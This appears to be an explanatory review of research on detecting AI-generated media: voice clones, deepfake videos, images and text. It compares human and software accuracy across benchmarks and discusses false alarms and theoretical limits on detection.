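Scam scripts don't seem to make AI voices easier to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged whether the voices in 16 clips about subjects such as bank fraud and lottery prizes were human or AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, and most of them mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The human speakers read scripted hesitations, which may have sounded less natural than the commercial AI voices. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the study can't show that people generally do worse than chance.

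### Do relatives and colleagues do better?

Somoray and colleagues found that familiarity generally helps people recognise deepfakes, but there is little evidence on voice clones of friends and colleagues. In an experiment by Barnekow and colleagues, reported in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases. Participants could also answer "no idea", so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it shows that knowing a colleague's voice is not reliable protection.

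Friends seem to notice differences that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. But participants rated only their impressions, and a friend who finds a voice slightly less pleasant may still believe it is real.

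Strangers also have trouble recognising genuine voices. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. The speakers were public figures, but in 78% of the trials the listener couldn't name the first one. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of judgments, and a different real recording of that person in only 69%. This may be why the clones seem less convincing here than in the study by Barrington and colleagues, where listeners matched genuine recordings almost perfectly. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two genuine recordings for two people. A relative may therefore be better than a stranger at recognising a real call, though not necessarily at catching a clone.

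Familiarity with a voice can also help a forger. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised whose voice a clone imitated, even though the clone didn't give them the same impression of the person. A mother who recognises her son's voice on the phone may take that as proof that he is calling.

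## Can AI-generated video be detected?

A short video takes longer to generate than a picture or a page of text, but usually only minutes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports generation times for five-second clips from three models that anyone can download. On a single Nvidia H200 processor, LTX 2.3 took about 3 minutes per clip, HunyuanVideo 1.5 about 12 and Wan 2.2 about 33. The processor rents for a few dollars an hour, so a clip would cost roughly ten cents to two dollars. Smaller models and lower resolutions can be much faster. According to *Synthetic Realities*, an earlier LTX model produced five seconds of low-resolution video in two seconds.

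Processing time doesn't include the work of checking and correcting clips. For *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) inspected every clip they generated, and if they found an anatomical error or a break in the movement, they changed the prompt or settings and tried again. A forger who wants a flawless clip may have to do the same. Commercial services require no hardware, and their safety filters block fairly little. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five services to animate frames from footage of wars, disasters and other crises, and received about 95% of the clips they requested.

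### Face swaps, talking heads and generated scenes

Fake videos differ in how much genuine footage they contain, which affects where a detector can find evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Video* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 221 works, divides them into local manipulation, audio-visual editing and full synthesis.

The best-known local manipulation is the face swap, which leaves the body and background of a genuine recording unchanged. As in still images, most of the evidence of the swap is around the new face.

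Audio-visual editing uses a voice recording to produce a lip-synchronised talking head, either by changing the lips in an existing video or by animating a photograph. A detector can check whether the lips match the sound and whether the voice matches the person.

Full synthesis generates the whole scene, either from a written description (text-to-video) or from a description and a picture (image-to-video). Leotta and colleagues note that one photograph of a real person can be enough. Because these videos have no boundary between genuine and altered parts, Hou and colleagues expect checkers to rely more on whether objects stay consistent, whether the events are plausible and where the file came from.

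Some techniques fall between these categories. Outpainting, one of the methods tested in *Synthetic Realities*, keeps a genuine video in the middle and generates new imagery around it.

### Frame-based, temporal and audio-visual detectors

A frame-based detector scores individual frames as if they were photographs and then combines the scores. Shykula and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 evenly spaced frames. An average can hide a flaw that appears in only a few frames. If 29 frames score 10 out of 100 for suspicion and three score 90, the average is only 17.5.

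Temporal detectors look for unnatural changes between frames. One of them, D3, uses second-order differences, which measure how abruptly a change speeds up or slows down. For a value x in three successive frames, the second-order difference is

x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁.

One detector, D3, measures how much the change from one video frame to the next differs from the change before it. For example, an object at positions 10, 12 and 14 moves by 2 each time, so the difference is 0. At positions 10, 12 and 17, it moves by 2 and then 5, so the difference is 3. D3 applies the same calculation to numerical features of the frames. Another detector, PwTF-DVD, analyses how quickly each pixel fluctuates over time. Other methods look for the faint colour changes that a pulse causes in the skin, but Hou and colleagues note that these methods need a high frame rate and an unobstructed face.

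Audio-visual detectors compare the picture with the sound. Some convert the speech and the lip movements into two sequences of symbols and count the mismatches. For example, a speaker must close their lips to say "m" or "b", so an open mouth at that moment is suspicious. Generators that produce picture and sound together may weaken this evidence. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes the lip synchronisation of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 as natural. Both DF26 and the crisis footage test by Liang and colleagues use silent clips, so they can't show how well audio-visual detectors work on video from such generators.

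Temporal detectors aren't necessarily more accurate than frame-based ones, even though they have more information. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared eight video detectors with twelve image detectors on four collections. The best of each type had almost the same average AUROC, about 80%. The kind of video a detector was designed for mattered more. FTCN, a face detector, scored 95% on one collection of altered faces but 64% on a collection of general scenes. DeMamba, a general detector, scored 52% on the same faces and 94% on the general scenes.

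The researchers then trained the image detectors on video frames and trained a second program to combine the frame scores. This raised the best average to 94%. But many of the fakes came from older generators, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors work on current ones.

### Results on recent generators

DF26, published in September 2026, covers videos of one person speaking in public, a kind that is useful for disinformation. Shykula and colleagues selected 271 genuine clips: 100 of people talking casually to a camera, 100 of studio interviews and 71 of official statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 described each clip from four of its frames, and seven generators made fakes from the descriptions. The three downloadable generators also made versions that started from the genuine first frame, bringing the total to 2,420 fakes. All clips are silent, last five seconds and have the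 same resolution, so detectors can't use sound, length or resolution as clues.

Researchers tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, and compared the results with those on CelebDF++, a newer collection of face swaps and animated faces.

| AUROC (%) | Type | CelebDF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | Frame-based | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| DFD-HR | Frame-based | 81.6 | 63.5 |
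| PwTF-DVD | Temporal | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| DFD-FCG | Temporal | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| Effort | Frame-based | 78.7 | 44.0 |

DFD-FCG had the highest score on CelebDF++ but was at chance on DF26. GenD-PE did best on DF26, though it still lost 20 points.

The averages hide large differences between generators. PwTF-DVD scored 93% on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 but 27% on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, so it usually rated a Veo clip as more genuine than a real one. PwTF-DVD and DFD-FCG both scored more than 20 points lower on commercial generators than on open ones. GenD-PE did better on the four commercial generators, averaging about 76%, compared with 71% on the open models.

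### Retraining on newer fakes

Outdated training data explains much of the failure on DF26. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE using only the official statements, with fakes from HunyuanVideo's image-to-video mode. They then tested it on the other two kinds of clip. It scored between 93% and 97% on Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, although it had not been trained on any of them. On the fourth commercial generator, Kling 3.0, it stayed at 70%.

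Other training data didn't help overall. Training on fakes from Wan 2.2 barely changed the average across all generators (76.0% before, 76.6% after), and training on fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%. Developers would therefore have to test which fakes make good training data, or use many generators and hope that one of them resembles the next release.

Leotta and colleagues ran a larger test with 20,445 fake videos of people, which they made with eight open generators and based on 1,363 real videos from FaceForensics++ and another collection. Twelve detectors designed for altered faces scored 13 to 55 points lower on the new fakes than on the old ones in FaceForensics++, with an average drop of 27 points. Three detectors designed for generated video scored only 41% to 71% across the test sets. Strong compression lowered the average score of all 15 detectors from 68% to 45%.

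Further training on the new fakes raised the scores of seven of nine detectors to between 96% and 99%, but some became much worse at detecting face manipulation. FTCN rose from 45% to 98% on generated videos but fell from 99.7% to 57% on FaceForensics++. DFD-FCG avoided this loss and scored 93% on the new fakes and 99% on the old ones. A platform could run separate detectors for the two kinds of fake, but it would have to deal with false alarms from both.

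Leotta and colleagues also trained the nine detectors from scratch on fakes from four generators and tested them on fakes from four others. Seven scored between 88% and 99%. These results are more encouraging than those on DF26, but the test may have been easier. The real videos used for training and testing came from the same collection, so detectors could have learned to recognise the look of that footage. DFD-FCG scored 87% on these fakes even without further training, compared with 50% on DF26.

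### Crisis footage and social media

Liang and colleagues built RA-Bench from 1,830 real clips of crises and other important events. Nine generators continued the scenes from their first frames, producing 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors had an average AUROC between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. At thresholds where they wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips, they caught on average only 3% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

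General-purpose models did somewhat better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of about 63%, ranging from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 75% on clips from LTX. GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real and caught only 3% to 4% of the fakes. When it was also asked for numerical ratings, they had an AUROC of 62%, so it would have done better with a different threshold. Newer general-purpose models may be more accurate, but the study doesn't include them.

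Skyra, a multimodal model trained specifically to detect generated video, seemed to do best, with a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Much of this came from the timestamps it received with each frame. It was far more likely to flag clips that ended at exactly five seconds, apparently because that had been a sign of a fake in its training data. When the researchers made all Wan 2.2 clips about five seconds long, one version of Skyra caught 96% of them instead of 34%. When they then replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy across all generators fell to 54%.

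Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to videos on social media by recompressing clips, halving their height and width, reducing the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a news badge. Across four configurations of Skyra and another specialised model, BusterX++, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46% to 1.4%. Recompression alone lowered it to 30%. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips, which a forger could do in seconds, lowered it to 14%, although the scene was the same.

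Genuine material in a fake can also make detection harder. The same five configurations detected an average of 70.5% of Wan 2.2 clips generated from text alone, 42.7% when the generator also received a genuine first frame, and 28.3% when it received genuine first and last frames. Conventional detectors showed no such steady decline.

### Human viewers

In the human part of the DF26 study, an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions of 30 silent clips. They caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly flagged 24.0% of the genuine clips. Shykula and colleagues describe the first figure as barely above chance, and their subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". But people who were guessing would have flagged only about 24% of the fakes too. Using both figures gives

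balanced accuracy = (52.6% + 76.0%) / 2 = 64.3%

d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) ≈ 0.065 + 0.706 ≈ 0.77.

The participants' d-prime of 0.77 is clearly above chance. If their impressions of fake and genuine clips vary equally, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%, close to the best detector's 70%. They missed nearly half of the fakes partly because they tended to answer "real". These fakes were still harder to recognise than the older ones in CelebDF++, where the same participants' results imply a d-prime of about 1.35.

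People and detectors had trouble with different generators, as the table shows for six of the ten sets of fakes.

| Generator | Fakes caught by people (%) | GenD-PE, AUROC (%) | PwTF-DVD, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 34.5 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 71.6 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5 | 76.6 | 26.7 |
| Wan 2.2, image-to-video | 33.6 | 66.1 | 87.7 |
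| LTX 2.3, image-to-video | 25.2 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

People flagged LTX image-to-video clips as AI-generated about as often as genuine ones, so they apparently couldn't tell them apart. Three detectors had an AUROC between 80% and 84% on these clips, so they relied on traces that viewers didn't notice. With Grok Imagine, people caught most of the fakes, while no detector scored above 67%. The figures for people are based on only 107 to 132 answers per generator, but the contrast between LTX and Grok Imagine is too large to be due to chance.

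Image-to-video may not always be harder for people to detect. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers detected 79% of image-to-video clips, 49% of outpainted clips and 43% of text-to-video clips. They flagged 36% of real clips as fake, so they were only slightly better than chance on text-to-video. The text-to-video clips came from Veo 3 and the image-to-video clips from an LTX model older than the one in DF26, so the generators may explain the difference.

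Viewers in another study did about as well as those in DF26. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, with fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were 62.5% accurate, with an average d-prime of 0.66 and almost no bias towards calling clips real or fake. On average, they predicted their own accuracy well, at 62%, but overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them.

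The 20 reviewers in RA-Bench flagged 60% of the fake clips and 23% of the real ones as fake, which implies a d-prime (a measure of how well they could tell the two apart) of about 1. They caught 69% of fakes from open generators and 53% of those from commercial generators. The lowest rate was 41%, for Seedance 2.0.

Leotta and colleagues had 118 people compare pairs of videos. When a generated video was paired with real footage, participants called the generated video fake in 40% of comparisons and found it more realistic than the real video in 24%. These results come from only ten pairs, and judging how well people could tell generated video from real footage would also require knowing how often they called the real videos fake.

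### Combining people and software

People do better than software on some kinds of video. After a US judge asked for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, researchers swapped two other people's faces into his video, and detectors couldn't classify the results correctly. The researchers suspected that the moving camera and the small, partly hidden face caused this. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian then tested 200 people and 95 detectors on two collections of videos (*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, 2026). DF40 contains mostly well-framed faces from YouTube, while CharadesDF contains phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home, along with face-swapped versions.

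| Accuracy (%) | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Average detector | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| People combined | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| Detectors combined | 86.9 | 60.7 |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1 | 92.4 |

The average person was 13 points more accurate than the average detector on DF40 and 25 points more accurate on the phone footage in CharadesDF. Comparing averages somewhat understates how useful software can be, since a user could choose one of the better detectors. That would have helped on DF40, where detectors' accuracy varied widely, but probably not much on CharadesDF, where nearly all were close to chance. Face size affected the accuracy of both people and detectors. On DF40, human accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest.

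To combine judgments, Postiglione and colleagues turned each one into a probability that the video was fake. They averaged these probabilities separately for people and detectors, giving more weight to judges who had been accurate on other videos, and then took the midpoint:

combined score = ½ × (people's average + detectors' average)

If the people's average score is 0.8 and the detectors' is 0.3, the combined score is 0.55 and the video counts as fake. About six people judged each video, so even the people-only result requires a small panel.

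Adding detectors to the panel raised accuracy by five points on DF40. On the phone footage, it barely changed accuracy but eliminated confident mistakes, where the score was off by more than 0.7. Such mistakes had affected 1% of videos when people judged without detectors.

Postiglione and colleagues also report that no video caused a confident mistake in both groups, and conclude that people and detectors complement each other. But each group made so few confident mistakes that an overlap would be unlikely even if the mistakes were unrelated. Better evidence is that people's confident mistakes were mostly fakes they took for real videos, while all eight of the detectors' were real videos they flagged as fake. The phone fakes were all face swaps, so the benefit of combining people and detectors may be different for fully generated scenes.

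RA-Bench suggests that some software makes the same mistakes as people. Liang and colleagues selected 633 fakes that five reviewers had all called real. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 34% of them, compared with 50% of fakes from the same mix of generators. Conventional detectors were close to chance on both sets (average AUROC 47.5% and 49.5%), so adding them to a panel would contribute little.

Human panels also cost more than software. Participants in the DF26 study typically took seven to nine seconds per clip. At $15 an hour, six people spending ten seconds each on a clip would cost about 25 cents, or $250,000 for a million clips. A newsroom could afford this for a few disputed videos, but a large platform would have to limit it to clips that software or users had already flagged.

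## When one study tests several media, where is the gap widest?

Commercial detectors do worst on video when tested on deepfakes from social media. Other tests rank the media differently, depending on the age of the fakes and the detectors' training data. Testing several media in one study avoids some problems of comparing separate papers, because one team collects the material, chooses the measures and runs all the detectors. But none of the tests below covers all four media, and some control fewer variables than they appear to.

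### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. It spans 88 websites and 52 languages. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so both the fakes and the genuine items are probably harder to classify than average. The collection has no text, and its images and videos all contain photorealistic faces.

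The study first ran three open-source detectors per medium without retraining them, then retrained all nine on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. It also tested 22 commercial detectors from seven companies.

| AUROC (%) | Open detectors, older test sets (average) | Open detectors, 2024 deepfakes (average) | Best retrained detector | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
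| Video | 93 | 55 | 82 | 79 |
| Audio | almost 100 | 51 | 92 | 93 |
| Image | 97 | 54 | 56 | 90 |

The paper's abstract sums up the difference between the first two columns as a fall of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, averaged over the three detectors for each medium:

fall = (old AUROC − new AUROC) / old AUROC

The audio detector AASIST, for example, fell 57%, from 100% to 43%. Averages calculated from the published scores match the stated ones for audio and images, but the video average comes out at 41%, which would make video's fall the smallest of the three.

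The 50% may come from a mistake with one detector, GenConViT. Its published AUROC on the 2024 videos is 63%. Swapping the labels for real and fake would make it 37%, and the average fall would then be exactly 50%. An AUROC of 37% would also explain why the paper says that no open detector scored above 58% and that retraining improved video detectors by 57.6% on average. The score was probably corrected in the tables but not in the text.

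Relative falls are a poor way to rank the media because they depend on the starting score. The video detector FTCN dropped from 87% to guessing and lost 43%, while a detector that dropped to guessing from a perfect score would have lost 50%. The scores on the 2024 deepfakes are more informative. They average between 51% and 55%, so the open detectors were close to useless in all three media.

### Retrained and commercial detectors

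The December 2024 versions of the commercial products did much better. The most accurate one for audio was right 89% of the time, compared with 86% for images and 78% for video. Video products also varied more in accuracy. The second-best was right 66% of the time and the third-best 59%, while the third-best audio product reached 86%. The researchers' contracts prevented them from naming the products, so a newsroom can't use the results to choose one.

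Retraining worked well for audio, fairly well for video and hardly at all for images. The most accurate retrained image detector, UFD, was right 63% of the time because it labelled every image fake. (One of the paper's tables lists another detector, NPR, at 69%, but a more detailed table gives 58%.) Chandra and colleagues blame the small number of images. Training used 60% of the 1,975 images, or fewer than 1,200, while the audio recordings, cut into four-second segments, provided about 30,000 training examples. The difference between the media may therefore mostly reflect the amount of training data.

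The good results for audio are also doubtful, because detectors helped to label the recordings. If the researchers couldn't trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only when it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They left out recordings whose status stayed unclear, which probably removed some of the fakes that detectors miss. In an earlier version of the paper, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) suggested that fake audio might be easier for software to recognise because there are fewer ways to manipulate audio, but warned that the labelling could explain the result. In the later version, they dropped this comparison and said that the labelling probably explains the result. The open detectors were also least accurate on audio before retraining, at 36% to 48%.

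Accuracy depended on the content as well as the medium. Before retraining, video detectors were 31% less accurate when a video mixed real and altered faces. Retraining roughly halved this loss but raised the loss on videos with altered bodies, objects or places from 17% to 35%. Retrained audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mainly because they missed more fakes. A forger could exploit this weakness by adding music to a recording, which takes no technical skill.

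All these results apply to 2024. The videos predate generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2, and the companies have probably updated their detectors since the test.

### The 90% estimate for forensic analysts

Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate on this material, a level that no commercial detector reached. They didn't test any analysts, and the estimate comes from the people who labelled the collection. The team's leader checked about 10% of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. Most of the disagreements were over whether to call an item "unknown". One person called an item real and the other fake in only 2.1% of the checked videos, 0.6% of the recordings and none of the images.

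Two people who rely on the same mistaken article will agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The labellers also had far more information than the detectors, because they searched for the original picture or recording, read fact-checkers' articles and compared clips with full-length footage. If the 90% is right, it reflects how well people can judge an item by investigating where it came from, and is little evidence of how well they can judge it by looking or listening. The leader checked only 243 to 342 items in each medium, too few to rank the media on such small differences.

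### People and software on faces and videos

*Is this real?*, published in January 2026, compares how well people and software detect fakes in two media. At the University of Florida, 2,203 students rated 200 faces, half of them AI-generated, and 1,901 others rated 70 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. The researchers also ran two detectors on each set.

On faces, the better detector recognised 97% of the fakes and 97% of the real ones. The students recognised 31% of the fakes and 67% of the real faces, or 49% overall. On videos, the students recognised 50% of the fakes and 75% of the real clips, or 63% overall. The better detector labelled most videos fake, so it recognised 83% of the fakes but only 14% of the real videos, or 49% overall. The other detector scored 39% overall.

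The University of Florida's public summary, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, states that people judged videos correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is slightly higher than the 63%. The students' AUROC was 67%, but AUROC isn't the share of correct answers.

The study used old fakes and old detectors. The faces came from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, the videos came from a 2020 collection called DFDC, and the detectors date from 2018 to 2020. The better face detector had been trained to recognise GAN images, so the test faces were a familiar kind of fake. For videos, the study avoided detectors trained on DFDC, such as GenConViT, because their training data might have included the test clips. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the comparison between faces and videos is also a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar fakes.

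A different choice of detectors could have reversed the result. The video detector GenConViT had an average AUROC of 96% on four older collections, including DFDC, while image detectors can fail completely on new generators, as UniFD did in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Groh and colleagues (2022) found people and software about equally accurate at detecting deepfake videos.

The human results are firmer, because each test had nearly 2,000 students or more. But people's advantage on videos may also depend on the generator. Ivory and colleagues' participants classified 65.5% of faces correctly when the fakes came from a newer image generator, slightly better than the students did on videos. The two tests in *Is this real?* also used different students and rating scales, and the videos included ten seconds of movement and, in about half of cases, sound.

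Individual ability seemed to matter more for videos than for faces. Factors such as analytical thinking, mood, skill with technology and age together explained about 10% of the variation in students' scores on videos but only about 1% on faces. Careful thinking probably helps little when a fake has no signs a viewer can notice.

### One toolkit for text, images and audio

*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 published detectors in one software package: 36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for audio. Users can run them on 22 test collections with the same commands. The package doesn't yet support video.

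The same measures can be calculated for every medium, but the published results follow each field's habits, mainly using AUROC for text, accuracy and average precision for images, and equal error rate for audio. The test collections also differ in age and difficulty, so the results can't be used to rank the media.

Results vary widely within one medium. Three simple text detectors based on word probabilities had an average AUROC of 48% to 50% on news summaries that a language model had rewritten. On rewritten stories, a trained detector called ReMoDetect averaged 98%. The image detector AEROBLADE was close to guessing on several sets of GAN images but 97% accurate on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. A researcher could therefore make either text or images look harder to detect by choosing which of these tests to report.

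Some published scores were also hard to reproduce. The original paper on a text detector called GECScore reported an AUROC of 89% on news summaries, but Ebrahimi and colleagues measured 45% with what they describe as the same settings. Other detectors came much closer to their published results. A table that copies scores from separate papers can therefore contain errors unrelated to the medium.

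### What high scores on benchmarks show

A detector can also score well without having learned much about forgery. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, examined this for video, images and audio. They took large models that had learned from unlabelled video, pictures or speech, without any training in recognising fakes. Each model turns an item into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. The researchers left the models unchanged and added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes

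score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

and learns only the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples.

These probes nearly matched the best specialised detectors. On video, the best probe had an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best detector. On images, which were faces cropped from videos, the AUROCs were 79.7% and 83.0%. On the speech collection ASVspoof 2019, the probe had an equal error rate of 4.8% and the best single detector 4.0%.

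Pagon and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks mostly reward a general understanding of pictures or sound. Another explanation is that general models pick up real traces of synthesis, which would fit the success of pretrained models in recent detection contests. The comparison also slightly favors the probes, because Pagon and colleagues tested a probe on every layer of each model and reported the best result. Someone without the correct answers might choose a bad layer, and the choice mattered a lot for images, where the same kind of probe scored 80% on the sixth layer and 48% on the eleventh.

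The results for individual generators are more useful for comparing media. The video probe was trained on fakes from only one generator, Open-Sora. Its AUROC across the generators tested ranged from 63% for Wan to 100% for Open-Sora. The image probe's AUROC ranged from 60% to 95%. The audio probe caught 89% of fakes on average, with a range of 39% to 100% across 84 speech generators. But that test included no genuine recordings, so a probe that labeled everything fake would have scored 100%.

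To find out why some generators were easier than others, Pagon and colleagues calculated a margin for each one:

margin = distance to genuine training items − distance to the nearest training fakes

If a generator's output is 10 units from the genuine items and 4 from the nearest training fakes, the margin is 6, and the probe will probably detect it. The margin correlated with detection at up to 0.74 for video, 0.70 for audio and 0.63 for images, so generators were easier to detect when their output resembled the training fakes. A benchmark can include dozens of generators but few that differ much from the training fakes, and one medium can look easier than another because its benchmark contains more near-copies of those fakes.

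### The four media side by side

No single study fills the following table, which combines results from this section and earlier ones.

| Medium | People, accuracy | Software, familiar or older fakes | Software, newer fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% (Diel and colleagues, 2024) | 97% of AI texts caught, no false positives (Desai and colleagues, 2026) | 34% of GPT-5.4 abstracts caught soon after its release (Ren and colleagues, 2026) |
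| Image | 54% (Pavão, 2025) | 91–96% balanced accuracy (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) | 52–79% balanced accuracy (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) |
| Audio | 64% (Barrington and colleagues, 2025) | equal error rate as low as 0.2% (Li and colleagues, 2026) | equal error rate of 40–50% (Li and colleagues, 2026) |
| Video | 64% (Shykula and colleagues, 2026) | AUROC of up to 94% (Shykula and colleagues, 2026) | AUROC of up to 70% (Shykula and colleagues, 2026) |

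The software scores are easier to compare when converted to balanced accuracy. An equal error rate of 40% means a balanced accuracy of 60%. An AUROC of 70% corresponds to about 64% if the scores of fake and genuine items are normally distributed with equal spread. The 34% for text becomes 67% if the detector still had almost no false positives. On this scale, the highest scores in the table fall from about 98% to 67% for text, from 96% to 79% for images, from almost 100% to 60% for audio and from 87% to 64% for video.

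Detection software thus loses a lot of accuracy on newer fakes in every medium, but the table is much weaker evidence about which medium loses most. The newer audio came from social media platforms, which had compressed it, while the newer images and videos came straight from the researchers' generators. The low score for text comes from a single model release and one kind of text, and it improved greatly after an update. Retraining also helped in the other media, but the best retrained speech detector still had an equal error rate of 28%.

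The human scores depend just as much on the choice of study. Using the figures from Ivory and colleagues would give 65.5% for images and 54% for audio, putting images above audio instead of below it.

### False alarms among 10,000 items

The differences between media look much larger when fakes are rare. Suppose again that 100 out of 10,000 items are fake. In the earlier example, a text detector with a hit rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% raised 97 correct alarms and about one false alarm. For video, the lowest pooled equal error rate in DF26 is 35.9%. A detector with that error rate would catch about 64 fakes and wrongly flag 3,554 genuine videos. About 99% of the text detector's alarms would be correct, compared with less than 2% of the video detector's.

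This comparison is uneven because the text detector was tested on long English documents written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, while the video detectors were tested on silent five-second clips and had been trained on much older fakes. The equal error rate is also measured at a threshold that nobody would choose when only 1% of items are fake.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more fakes. If the scores for fake and genuine videos follow normal curves of equal spread, a video detector limited to a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about five of the 100 fakes and still raise 99 false alarms. At the text detector's rate of 0.01%, it would probably catch none. The difference in thresholds therefore explains the many false alarms but not the video detector's poor ability to tell fake from genuine.

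Text detectors also seem to fail less disruptively when a new generator comes out. If the hit rate dropped to 34%, as Ren and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, the detector would miss 66 of the 100 fakes. But the human texts wouldn't change, so there would still be only about one false alarm. People could trust the alarms, but they couldn't assume that an unflagged text was written by a human.

The commercial results in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* allow a fairer comparison for the other three media. The paper doesn't give these products' false-positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other figures. The best video product caught 77% of 964 fakes, or about 742. Since 77% of its alarms were correct, it must have flagged about 222 of the 1,072 real videos, or 21%. The same calculation gives the following estimates for 10,000 items, 100 of them fake.

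| Most accurate commercial product | Fakes caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 79 | about 380 | 17% |
| Audio | 84 | about 700 | 11% |
| Video | 77 | about 2,050 | 4% |

The three products catch similar numbers of fakes, but the video product raises about five times as many false alarms as the image product. Audio and images also rank differently than they do by accuracy, because the audio product catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. Another image product, slightly less accurate overall, would catch only 71 fakes and raise about 110 false alarms, so about 39% of its alarms would be correct.

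## Why would one medium be harder to check than another?

Video detectors may raise more false alarms than text detectors because video is inherently harder to check, or because developers have trained video detectors on less suitable material. The best-supported cause is unfamiliar data, since detectors in every medium fail on fake or genuine items that differ from their training examples. Experiments also show that sound, images and video are harder to check if they are compressed before they reach the detector. Instruction training seems to make chatbot text easier to recognise. But it is conjecture that the other media are harder to check because their generators lack an equivalent, and that fake video resembles real video more closely than AI text resembles human writing.

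### Overlap between AI output and genuine material

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of items, and it limits how accurate even an ideal detector can be. Suppose 60% of AI-written sentences and 40% of human ones contain a certain feature, and no other test separates them better. TV is then 0.2, so no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 20 points.

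Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a bound on the AUROC. At a false-positive rate F, the hit rate can't exceed F + TV, and it can't exceed 100% either. The area under the best curve that these limits allow is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and AI-generated content is 0.2, even an ideal detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2²/2 = 0.68. With its false positive rate capped at 1%, it would catch at most 21% of fakes. Catching 90% under the same cap requires a TV of at least 0.89.

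The bound applies to any medium, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. They support this with a small artificial language and with GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to ordinary web text. Current chatbots don't seem to fit the assumption. TV is always at least the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. Desai and colleagues measured a 97% hit rate with almost no false positives, which implies a TV of about 0.97 or more for fully human and fully AI-written documents like theirs.

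A detector's low score doesn't prove that the distributions of real and generated media overlap. The video detector GenD-PE had an AUROC of 66.5% on clips from Grok Imagine, which is possible with a total variation distance as low as 0.18. After Shykula and colleagues retrained it on fakes from a different generator, it scored at least 93% on most of the same clips. That requires a distance of at least 0.63, so the original detector had missed differences that were already in the clips.

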